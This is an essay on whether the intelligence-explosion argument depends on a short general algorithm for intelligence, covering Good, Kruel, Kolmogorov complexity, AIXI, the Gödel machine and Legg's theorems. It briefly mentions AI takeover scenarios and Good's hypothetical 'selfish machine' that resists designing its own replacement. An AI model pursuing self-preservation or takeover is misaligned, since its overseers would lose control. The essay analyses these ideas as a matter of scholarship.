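# Does the intelligence explosion argument need a simple self-improving algorithm, and what does information theory say about one?

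## The argument and the assumption it is said to make

An intelligence explosion is a run of improvements in which each more capable system helps to build the next, faster and faster. The core idea, which dates from the early decades of computing, is that if machines become better than people at designing machines, people no longer set the pace of progress. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves whatever does the improving, whether that is the system itself or its successor, the next system in the chain. The first program in the chain, which people have to write, is called the seed program.

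Critics have long suspected that the intelligence explosion argument tacitly depends on there being a short, general algorithm for intelligence that someone could find by chance. Some add that information theory rules out such an algorithm. The argument's first statement helps show whether it needs this assumption.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had the core of it by the end of the 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people have designed a good enough machine they can set it to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs roughly like this:

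1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

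Steps 1 to 3 are close to being true by definition. If people built the first such machine, and it is a much better designer than they are, then it can plausibly build something better than itself, at least once. Step 4 requires much more. The gains have to repeat, and at a growing pace, and the definition guarantees neither. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 1% better than the second, the fourth 0.1% better than the third, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet none is ever more than about 11% better than the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the explosion idea, acknowledged that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably".

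The argument contains no claim about a simple algorithm, and Good's own guesses about the first machine suggest that it would be complex. He thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he expected the machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". From a rough calculation, he also thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", meaning that it would do a huge number of operations at once. He declined to guess the principles of later machines, since other machines would be designing them. Good (1962) had already considered a selfish machine that might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested that it could improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger", which would involve no new algorithm.

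(Good also thought it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument is conditional on someone building the first machine, so the miss doesn't tell us much about the inference.)

### Kruel's charge

The charge that the intelligence explosion argument rests on a simple algorithm is clearest in a set of posts by Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity that asked for donations partly on the grounds that an intelligence explosion could wipe out humanity. Between 2011 and 2013 he also published interviews with various people about AI and its possible risks, as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* records.

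People close to the institute described the explosion as "disjunctive", meaning that it could come about by many different paths, like the evolution of eyes, and only one of them has to work. Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, replied that these paths share requirements that must all be met. In his example, a woman called Mary will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine, which makes the trip look likely. But she also needs money and the shop has to be open, and more reasons for shopping won't help if it is shut.

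One reader of Kruel's post pointed out that logicians can rewrite any such claim either as a list of alternatives or as a list of joint requirements, so calling it one or the other proves nothing by itself. Another liked the post but complained that Kruel had not said which requirements he meant, and so had only left open the possibility that the risk was small.

The list came four months later. Kruel (2012), in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, wrote that a lot of assumptions would have to be right for people to discover, overnight, simple algorithms that "can then be improved to self-improve explosively". He set out these premises (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's):

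- P1: Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
- P1.b: Running a simple algorithm fast is enough to outsmart and overpower humanity.
- P2: Fast recursive self-improvement is physically possible.
- P3: It is economically feasible.
- P3.b: An AGI can create or acquire the resources, technology or support from a civilisation that it needs.
- P4: Dangerous self-improvement is what happens by default when someone creates an AGI.
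- P5: People will develop AGI quickly.

He then wrote the probability of an explosion, which the forum nicknamed "FOOM", as the probability that all the main premises hold:

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

where ∧ means "and". He thought there were more premises still, for instance that each level of intelligence can cope with its own complexity.

The formula is correct but limited, and it is easy to misuse because the five premises aren't independent. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so P1 and P2 add no further doubt for someone who already accepts P3. The probability of the first three together is just the probability of P3. If all five premises were independent, their joint probability would be 59% at 90% each and 1% at 40% each, but multiplying five separate probabilities this way counts some doubts twice.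 Going through the premises one at a time can still be useful, as long as each new probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

The simple algorithm is named only in P1.b, which has no term of its own in the formula and concerns beating humanity rather than self-improvement. It is also implicit in P5, where Kruel asked what evidence there is for some principle that, once discovered, would let people grow superhuman intelligence overnight. Good's argument has no counterpart to P5. People could take a century of slow, expensive work to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and the explosion could still follow.

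So the charge doesn't fit Good very well, though it fits some of Kruel's contemporaries better. In a companion post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel complained that people often cite AIXI as proof that a simple algorithm could in principle improve itself to a superhuman level. AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically and that no computer can run exactly. Kruel accepted that AIXI proves there is a general theory of intelligence, but he denied that this brings anyone closer to a working machine, any more than the abstract idea of a computer with infinite memory gives anyone a supercomputer.

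Kruel objected to putting numbers on informal arguments. If forced, he said, he would probably give 1%, and he was uncomfortable even with that. The estimate was for a specific scenario in which someone very soon stumbles on a simple algorithm that runs on a digital computer, people improve it until it can improve itself, and it then becomes superhuman and takes over the universe. He did not rule this out, and he added that AI could be dangerous without any explosion. The 1% is therefore not his probability for danger from AI, or for Good's conclusion given unlimited time. In the companion post, he did ask whether the evidence made an intelligence explosion "easily larger than 1%" likely, and answered that he didn't think so. His reasons were mostly about how discoveries happen, which he attributed more to experiment and luck than to computing power.

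### Four things "a simple algorithm exists" can mean

Kruel's phrase packs several claims together, and much of the disagreement comes from people defending one of them while their critics attack another. Someone who asserts that a simple algorithm for intelligence exists could mean any of the following:

1. Its description is short.
2. People can find it.
3. It runs on physical hardware in useful time.
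4. People, or the program itself, can improve it many times over.

None of these obviously follows from the others. A program can be very short and still never be found unless something guides the search. A 1,000-bit program takes up as much room as 125 characters of text, but there are 2^1000 bit strings of that length, or about 10^301, which is far too many to search through.

A short program can also be useless because it takes too long to run, even when everyone knows what it is. The standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and it holds if at least one of the three has the value named. The task is to determine whether some choice of values makes every condition hold. A program of perhaps a dozen lines can do this correctly for any list by checking the 2^n choices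 one by one and stopping at the first that works. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30 choices, and a machine that checks a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. With 200 variables it would need about 5 × 10^34 years.

The same puzzle also shows that a fixed task can leave a great deal of room for better programs. Michael Littman, a computer scientist whom Kruel interviewed, explained in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that over two or three decades researchers had found methods that take c^n steps instead of 2^n, for smaller and smaller values of c. If c were 1.3, say, 100 variables would take about 2.5 × 10^11 steps, which the machine above would get through in well under a second. The task hasn't changed and neither has the hardware. (Littman, as it happens, also gave 1% when Kruel asked him for the chance of superhuman intelligence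 within five years of human-level AI with a fast internet connection.)

The fourth claim can fail while the other three hold. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers takes a few lines, has been known for more than two thousand years, and runs almost instantly. But a reader commenting under Kruel's companion post noted that the best algorithms for this problem are provably very close to the best possible, so a program for improving them would soon have nothing left to improve. Conversely, programmers keep improving software that is millions of lines long, and its description is not short.

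Good's argument requires that people find a workable design for the first machine, that the machine run in useful time, and that the improvements keep coming. It does not require the design to have a short description. A short description might be easier to find, or a small group might suddenly come across one. Shortness therefore affects how an explosion would begin and how much warning anyone would get, but it doesn't settle whether one can happen.

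### Measuring the length of a recipe

Of the four claims, only the one about length concerns something mathematicians have defined exactly. The critics who appeal to information theory rely on that definition.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops.

The first string is all zeros. A program can print it with a loop that says "print 0, a million times". The loop has a fixed length, and writing the number one million takes about 20 bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), a set of notes on the subject, shows that a string of n identical symbols needs only a constant plus about log n bits, so K is tiny for this string.

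The second string is the first million digits of pi. It looks random, and storing it digit by digit would take about 3.3 million bits. But a short program can calculate pi to any number of places, and specifying where to stop again takes only about 20 extra bits. K is therefore at most a few thousand bits, and probably much less.

The third string records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Almost certainly, no program that prints this string is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

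The pi string written in binary would be indistinguishable by eye from the coin tosses, but their complexities differ enormously. K measures how much someone must specify to reproduce a string, not how intricate or useful the string is. Coin tosses have about the highest K possible for a string of their length, yet they are useless. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives this as a reason to doubt that K is a helpful measure of complexity. For self-improvement, it means that a rise in K is no sign of a rise in ability.

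K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose that U and V are two languages in which one can write any program. A programmer who has a short program in V can run it in U by first adding an interpreter, which is a U program that carries out V programs. So

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V)

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest such interpreter. That length is the same for every x. For strings of millions of bits it hardly matters. For a claim that intelligence has a recipe of a few hundred bits it could matter a good deal, since someone could always invent a language with a one-word command for "be intelligent" and hide the real length in the interpreter.

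K also cannot be computed in general. Suppose that some program P could compute K(x) for any x. A programmer could then write a second program that contains P, goes through all strings in order of length, uses P to find the complexity of each, and prints the first string z whose complexity is greater than the second program's own length. But because the second program prints z, the complexity of z is at most that program's length. This is a contradiction, so P cannot exist. In practice, this means that decades of failing to find a short program for some task would not show that there is none, although writing one would show that it exists.

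Finally, running time plays no part in the definition, so a program that takes 10^34 years to stop can still count as short. If a 3-SAT puzzle with 200 variables has a solution, and x is the first one the dozen-line program would reach, then K(x) is at most the length of that program plus the length of the puzzle, even if no machine could ever print x this way. K gives an exact meaning to "the description is short", but it doesn't establish whether people can find the program, run it in useful time or keep improving it.

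### Four views

People who have thought about Kruel's charge have ended up, roughly, in one of four places:

- A short general algorithm for intelligence exists, and someone may find it and use it as a seed program.
- No such algorithm exists, because intelligence is made up of a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill that no short recipe can replace.
- A closed system, meaning a program that receives no data and no random bits from outside after it starts, cannot make itself smarter, because nothing it produces can contain information that was not already there.
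- An explosion needs no short algorithm, only systems of whatever length that can build better successors again and again, which is how the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, presents Good's idea.

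## The view that a short general algorithm for intelligence exists

Some mathematics supports the idea of a short algorithm for intelligence. Theorists have defined an ideal predictor and an ideal agent, each in about one line of mathematics, and they have good reasons to think nothing could learn from data much better. But no computer can run either of them exactly, and the versions a computer could run in principle are far too slow to be useful. So people who expect a short algorithm that works in practice tend to argue from the human brain.

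### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked on how to predict the next symbol of a sequence without knowing what produced it. Infinitely many explanations fit any data, so a predictor needs a rule for preferring some to others. The traditional rule is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Solomonoff induction makes this rule exact. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation, discards those whose output conflicts with the data, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. The probability of each possible next symbol is then proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it.

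Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 100-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 120-bit program prints "01" four times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, the predictor would give a probability of almost 1 to the next bit being 0. If the next bit were 1, that would rule out the shorter program, and the predictor would use the longer one.

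The weight 2^(−ℓ) is the chance of producing a given program by tossing a coin for each of its bits. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, accordingly wrote the probability of a sequence x as

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. There is also a guarantee. If the sequence really comes from a program of K bits, take the probability that the predictor gave to each symbol that actually came next, subtract it from 1, and square the result. Added up over the whole infinite future, these squared errors come to at most ½ · ln 2 · K, or about 0.35K. For a 1,000-bit program the limit is about 347. Each time the predictor gives the right symbol less than an even chance, it uses up more than 0.25 of that, so this can happen at most 1,386 times, however long the sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar result for data with randomness in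 them, provided that some program can compute the odds. Hutter concluded that, computing costs aside, sequence prediction has a universal solution.

Calculating ξ(x) exactly would take infinite computation, because it requires determining which programs will ever print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others run forever without printing, and no general test can tell them apart. Running more programs for longer brings a computer's estimate of ξ(x) up towards the true value, but in general nobody can tell how close the estimate is.

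### AIXI

A predictor only watches. AIXI extends Solomonoff's idea to an agent that acts. In each cycle k the agent outputs an action y_k and receives a perception x_k, part of which is a number, the reward r_k. The environment is some unknown program q that turns actions into perceptions, and the agent cares about rewards up to a final cycle m. AIXI's next action is

y_k = argmax_{y_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{y_{k+1}} Σ_{x_{k+1}} … max_{y_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

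where the last sum runs over every program q that answers the actions y_1 … y_m with the perceptions x_1 … x_m. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weighting, applied to environments. Any program that conflicts with the agent's experience so far drops out.
- (r_k + … + r_m) is the total reward in one imagined future.
- Each Σ_x adds up the perceptions that might follow an action, so that likelier ones count for more.
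- Each max_y assumes that the agent will choose the best action available at that later point, given what it will have seen by then.
- argmax picks the action that starts the best plan. In the next cycle the whole calculation begins again.

Suppose, for example, that the agent has two levers and that only two programs fit its experience. Under a 20-bit program, lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives nothing. Under a 23-bit program, A gives 1 and B gives 5. The shorter program has 2^3 = 8 times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for A and 5/9 for B, so AIXI pulls A. With ten cycles left, pulling A throughout gives a total of 10. Pulling B once, and then whichever lever turns out to be better, gives 9 with probability 8/9 and 50 with probability 1/9, which averages 13.6. So AIXI tries B, without needing a separate rule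 that tells it to explore.

Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he did not prove it. He did show that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. AIXI also scores highest on the measure of intelligence that he defined, but this follows from the definition, because the measure weights environments the same way AIXI does. The guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor doesn't extend to AIXI, because a bad guess is only one error, while a bad action can lose an agent all its later reward.

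Even so, the definition is remarkably short. Hutter noted that many AI researchers think intelligence is too complicated to condense into a few formulas, and he disagreed "from a theoretical point of view". (From a practical point of view he partly agreed. To keep the computing manageable, he thought, designers should build in special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them.)

His theory can be this short because it covers only how much data an agent needs, not how long the agent must compute. He gave the example of RSA, a standard cipher that anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a large public number. The instruction "find the factors, then decrypt" is very short, so AIXI would need hardly any data to learn it, but carrying it out on a large key would take far longer than anyone could wait.

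### Levin search

The obvious repair is to take running time into account. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method, now known as Levin search or universal search, for problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. In its i-th phase, the method runs every program of length ℓ up to i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps and checks the output. Short programs get more time than long ones, and every program gets twice as much time in each new phase. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds within roughly 2^ℓ · t steps.

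Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps, or around a second on an ordinary computer. The same computer would need about 36,000 years to find a 60-bit program with the same running time.

Theorists like the method because the factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If a fast way to factor numbers exists, Levin search is slower by the same factor on ten-digit numbers as on ten-thousand-digit numbers. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how their running times grow and ignore constant factors, and by that standard Levin search matches the best program. But the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber put the constant at typically far above 10^1000, and in *Gödel Machines* (2003) he called the usual notation, which hides such constants, "sometimes quite misleading". A factor of 10^1000 corresponds to a program of only about 3,300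 bits, or some 415 characters of text.

Reusing old solutions can greatly shorten the search for new ones. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver extends Levin search by spending half its time on candidates that build on its latest success. If an old solution supplies all but 20 bits of a new 1,000-bit program, about a million candidates remain instead of 10^301. This is a modest form of the compounding that an intelligence explosion requires, but it depends on the problems arriving in a helpful order.

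### Hutter's bounded agent

Levin search doesn't work for agents, because testing one way of behaving could take up an agent's whole life. Hutter's way round this was to judge programs by proofs instead of trials. His agent AIXItl has a limit l on the length of the programs it considers and a limit t on how long each may run per decision. It works like this:

1. Generate every string of a certain length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
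2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

None of the remaining programs can give an estimate that is too high, so the agent can rely on the highest one. Hutter proved that, measured by these guaranteed estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any single program within the limits that has a short enough proof that its estimates are never too high. AIXItl is very short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. So if any program can match a person, and its choices can be justified by proof, a short program can match it too. This is the closest theoretical result to a proof that a short general algorithm exists.

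Each decision takes up to about t · 2^l steps. There are about 10^301 programs of length l = 1,000 bits, which is much shorter than anyone would expect an intelligent program to be. Even if each of them needed only one step, a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would take about 10^283 seconds to make one decision, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had been such a computer since the beginning, together they would have performed about 4 × 10^115 steps, enough to run every 384-bit (48-character) program for one step.

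Faster hardware helps little here, because a computer a million times faster can handle programs only 20 bits longer. The proof stage might leave far fewer than 10^301 programs to run, but that stage itself takes about l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and Hutter expected l_P to be much larger than l.

The calculation rules out trying every program, but a 1,000-bit program that is both clever and fast could still exist, since running one program takes little compute once somebody has it.

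### The Gödel machine

AIXItl and Levin search never change their own search procedures, so their huge overhead never shrinks. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the machine as the strictest mathematical form of recursive self-improvement.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher that runs alongside it, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, the resources its actions use and the rewards they bring, what its designers know about the environment, and its initial code. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected reward than leaving everything as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

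If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that favours switching therefore also shows that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the original search strategy. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible, so the machine needs no separate level of code for improving the code that makes improvements.

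Some useful proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime to carry out, proving that it is worthwhile may be simple, even without knowing exactly how much reward it will bring. Other proofs may be out of reach. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some improvements that would help, as well as those whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. The first proof searcher is a form of Levin search, the slow process that the machine is meant to replace, so finding the first rewrite will also be slow unless its proof is easy to find.

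Schmidhuber answered that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. I don't think that's right, because people often adopt a change without any proof when it has done well in tests. One of Schmidhuber's own earlier systems worked similarly. It modified itself, measured whether rewards had since come in faster, and undid the changes that had not helped. He regarded the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, but it was the earlier system that had learned to solve an actual task. For the Gödel machine he left one practical question open, namely which useful theorems its builders should supply as axioms so that it needn't prove them from scratch.

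### Wang's model of efficient self-improvement

All of these methods are slow because they have so little information about where to search. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines a class of systems that repeatedly write new software, where each new piece should be better at writing the next. It shows that computable and efficient systems exist for a restricted version of this class. In simulations, their running time grew only logarithmically with the size of the search space.

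The base-2 logarithm of 2^1000 is 1,000, so a search whose number of steps grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates would need some multiple of 1,000 steps where an exhaustive search needs about 10^301. Similarly, you can find a number between one and a million in at most 20 questions by asking whether it is above or below some value. This works only because each answer rules out half of the remaining numbers, whereas a wrong guess on a combination lock that gives no other feedback rules out just one combination.

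Wang's result shows that efficient self-improvement is logically possible. It doesn't settle whether finding a real AI program that is slightly better at writing AI software helps enough in finding one that is much better, because the result comes from a simulation of a restricted formal model. The running times also come from that simulation rather than from a proof.

### Does AIXI tell us anything about machines people could build?

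The numbers above support Kruel's claim that AIXI does not bring a working machine any closer. AIXItl is short because it contains no knowledge about the world, and it makes up for this by trying everything.

Hutter replied that he had reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", which he thought was progress even if those questions are very hard. He also argued that an uncomputable ideal may still guide the design of computable methods. For example, the minimum description length principle is a practical descendant of Solomonoff induction. Statisticians use it to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. Hutter hoped that researchers could scale AIXI down in a similar way.

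These are good reasons to study AIXI, but they don't show that a fast algorithm is also short. Hutter himself wrote that evolution has done an enormous amount of computing and may have stored results in our genes that guide human reasoning and that no simple program could recover quickly. In that case, no efficient algorithm could be derived, even in principle, from a simple definition of intelligence. He called this a more serious problem than the familiar argument that brains use physics that no computer can imitate.

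### The argument from the brain

Human brains work fast enough to be useful, so they are better evidence on this point than AIXI. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the most developed recent case from brains in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, don't have.

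Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and that evolution has repeated across about 100 million similar units. For those who doubt this, he argues from the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit into the genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can also take up industrial design or learn to steer a new kind of robot without being re-engineered, and Byrnes expects a single AI design to do the same.

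He drew some striking conclusions:

- Training a human-level system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming graphics card.
- Once the new approach was doing anything that looked like general intelligence, between 0 and 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.
- This last stretch would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run crossed both thresholds.
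- All this might be 5 to 25 years away, though he offered those numbers without much confidence.

Byrnes accepted that profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier. But he gave exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and noted that hard mathematical problems can have proofs that look elegant once found. The Riemann hypothesis has carried a million-dollar prize for years and was still open when he wrote in 2025, but that doesn't show that its proof must be long.

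Readers disagreed with Byrnes on several points. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one replied that much of what makes LLMs work also has a simple core, which would fit in "a short 30 page guide", and that it still took many years of research to get there. This seems to me the strongest objection, because even a short recipe may not be quick to find or perfect. Byrnes thinks LLMs are a special case because they learn mostly by imitating human text, which brings impressive results early but makes further progress hard. He expects that a system that had to work everything out for itself would look useless for a long time, but would pass human level soon after reaching it. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. In a note added in July 2026, he repeated that the long run of small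 improvements behind LLMs comes from their reliance on data and computing power and would not apply to brain-like AI.

The AlphaZero comparison is suggestive, but board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and research doesn't.

Other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that the algorithm is still undiscovered. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader added that several different network designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the designs might all share the same flaw. If the first reader is right, a short general algorithm exists and people are already using it, but they mostly lack computing power and training. This version of the short-algorithm view does not involve a sudden future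 discovery.

Another reader thought that Byrnes had underestimated the brain's complexity, since cells may assemble parts of its algorithm with machinery outside the genes. Another complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported his boldest claims. That criticism is fair for his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, because he gives reasons to expect a small number but no calculation that leads to that range.

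One reader saw no reason to expect anyone to find the algorithm within ten years if LLMs stalled, given how long neuroscientists have been looking. Another answered that experiments have only recently become affordable. By that reader's rough estimate, buying as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the price would fall to about $30,000 within five years. Cheap experiments would help the search even without a better understanding of the brain.

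### If the best method is already known, what is left to improve?

Another objection to the intelligence explosion is based on the premise that a short general algorithm exists. If theorists already know the optimal way to learn and act, nobody can invent a better one, and only approximations and hardware can still be improved.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) used a scale of intelligence that scores an agent between 0 and 1 according to its average performance across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest score. Hutter wrote that this upper limit, taken at face value, makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

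He compared it to games. A world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe could never have an intelligence explosion, because a player soon learns to play perfectly and then cannot improve, however fast the computers get. Chess also has a known perfect method, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer can carry it out, so players can keep improving for a very long time. All progress in chess programs has come from better approximations and better hardware, and the programs now beat every human player. Improvements that are "only approximations" can therefore be very large. In general intelligence, they include everything between AIXItl's 10^301 steps and a program that answers in a second.

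The room for improvement depends on where people stand on the scale. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the top, but he couldn't rule it out. He also pointed out that a tiny advantage on the scale might decide a competition, as fractions of a second do in sport.

The objection is more serious when it concerns the best method that real hardware can run. If researchers found an algorithm close to that limit, software could improve little further, and progress would have to wait for more or faster computers. Hutter thought an explosion with fixed computing power was implausible even if the algorithms kept improving. Nobody knows where the practical limit lies, but the sudden discovery of a very good algorithm would produce a jump in ability that used up much of the available improvement, leaving less room for the run of further improvements that Good described.

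Byrnes largely accepts the jump. He lists improvements that could take AI beyond human level, including more neurons, higher speed, better motivation, and copies that share what they learn. Several of these need no new algorithm. He thinks AI would become superintelligent quickly even if no AI helped design its successor. Self-improvement could then speed this up further, but by that point, he asked, "does it even matter?"

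## The view that intelligence has no short recipe

Most people who doubt that intelligence has a short recipe argue from experience, citing how inventions happen, how brains develop, and how much each person depends on other people. A theorem also supports their view by showing that any computer program able to learn a wide enough range of patterns has to be long.

### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor can learn any sequence that a program can print, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a predictor that a computer can run cannot be both short and almost as general as Solomonoff's.

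His rules for predictors are lenient. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It may use as much time, memory and data from the sequence as it needs, as long as it always gives an answer. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, even if nobody knows when it has made the last one.

Even so, for any predictor p there is a sequence that p gets wrong every time. To build it:

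1. Ask p for its guess before it has seen anything, and make the first symbol the opposite.
2. Show p that symbol, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite.
3. Carry on like this forever.

Suppose p predicts whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and predicts 0 when there is a tie. It predicts 0 at the start, so the first symbol of the contrary sequence is 1. Now 1 is ahead, so p predicts 1 and the second symbol is 0. The counts are tied again, so p predicts 0 and the third symbol is 1. The contrary sequence is therefore 101010…, a simple pattern, yet p gets every symbol wrong. A better predictor could predict this pattern correctly, but it would have a contrary sequence of its own.

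A program that prints the contrary sequence needs only a copy of p and a short loop that runs p and flips its guesses. So if ω is the contrary sequence, and K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that prints it forever,

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the length of the loop, which is the same for every p. Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It doesn't learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be more than n. Putting the two together gives n < K(p) + c, or

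K(p) > n − c

If the loop takes, say, 200 bits, then a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must be longer than 9,800 bits. Guessing at random doesn't help p much, because the loop can estimate the odds that p gives to each symbol and output the less likely one. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because no program can run it, so no program can print its contrary sequence.

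Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this length exist. His predictor runs every program of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. The difficulty, as with Solomonoff's predictor, is telling programs that have stopped printing from slow ones, so Legg built in h, the number of these programs that never stop printing. The predictor waits until h programs have printed far enough and ignores the rest. Once the sequence is long enough, those h programs are exactly the ones that print forever.

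Writing down h takes about n bits, so h makes up almost the whole predictor. But h contains no vocabulary, physics or practical skills, so the theorem only weakly supports the idea that intelligence consists of many pieces of knowledge. It shows that a certain kind of generality needs a long program, but the length of Legg's predictor comes from a fact about which programs stop.

### Predictors that nobody can certify

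His other main result is that, beyond some level, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this generality. Given a set of axioms from which only true statements follow, one can write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then prints that predictor. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the search code and n. If the axioms and the code take 800 bits, the program for n = 10,000 is about 820 bits long.

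If the search printed a predictor p, then K(p) would be at most 820 bits, but the theorem above requires nearly 10,000. So the search never succeeds, even though infinitely many suitable predictors exist. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, such searches start to fail at about n = 1,000.

He concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. This would matter much more to anyone who refused to switch on a system without a proof of its full generality than to people who build systems, test them and keep what works. Even the Gödel machine needs to prove only that a particular change is worth making.

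### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case. A predictor that fails on one simple sequence in Legg's sense may still do extremely well on nearly every sequence it is given, including ones far more complex than itself.

For example, a sequence might consist of a gigabyte of random data, about 8 billion bits, repeated forever. No program much shorter than 8 billion bits is likely to print this sequence, but a predictor only a few lines long can learn it. The predictor finds the shortest block that, when repeated, gives everything seen so far, and assumes that the block will keep repeating. It gets about half of the first 8 billion bits wrong and almost none after that. The same code works for a repeated terabyte, though it needs more memory to store the data.

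Legg proved more generally that a single predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, except perhaps at some early symbols. This limit is very loose, since at the 400th symbol it allows about 2.6 × 10^120 steps, more than a universe full of atom-sized supercomputers could have performed by now. The individual sequences that only long predictors can learn all exceed this limit, and Legg described them as "practically impossible to compute". His theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short predictor for patterns that something in the physical world could produce.

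(The short predictor is no use in practice. To guess the symbol after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps altogether. Like AIXItl, it tries everything.)

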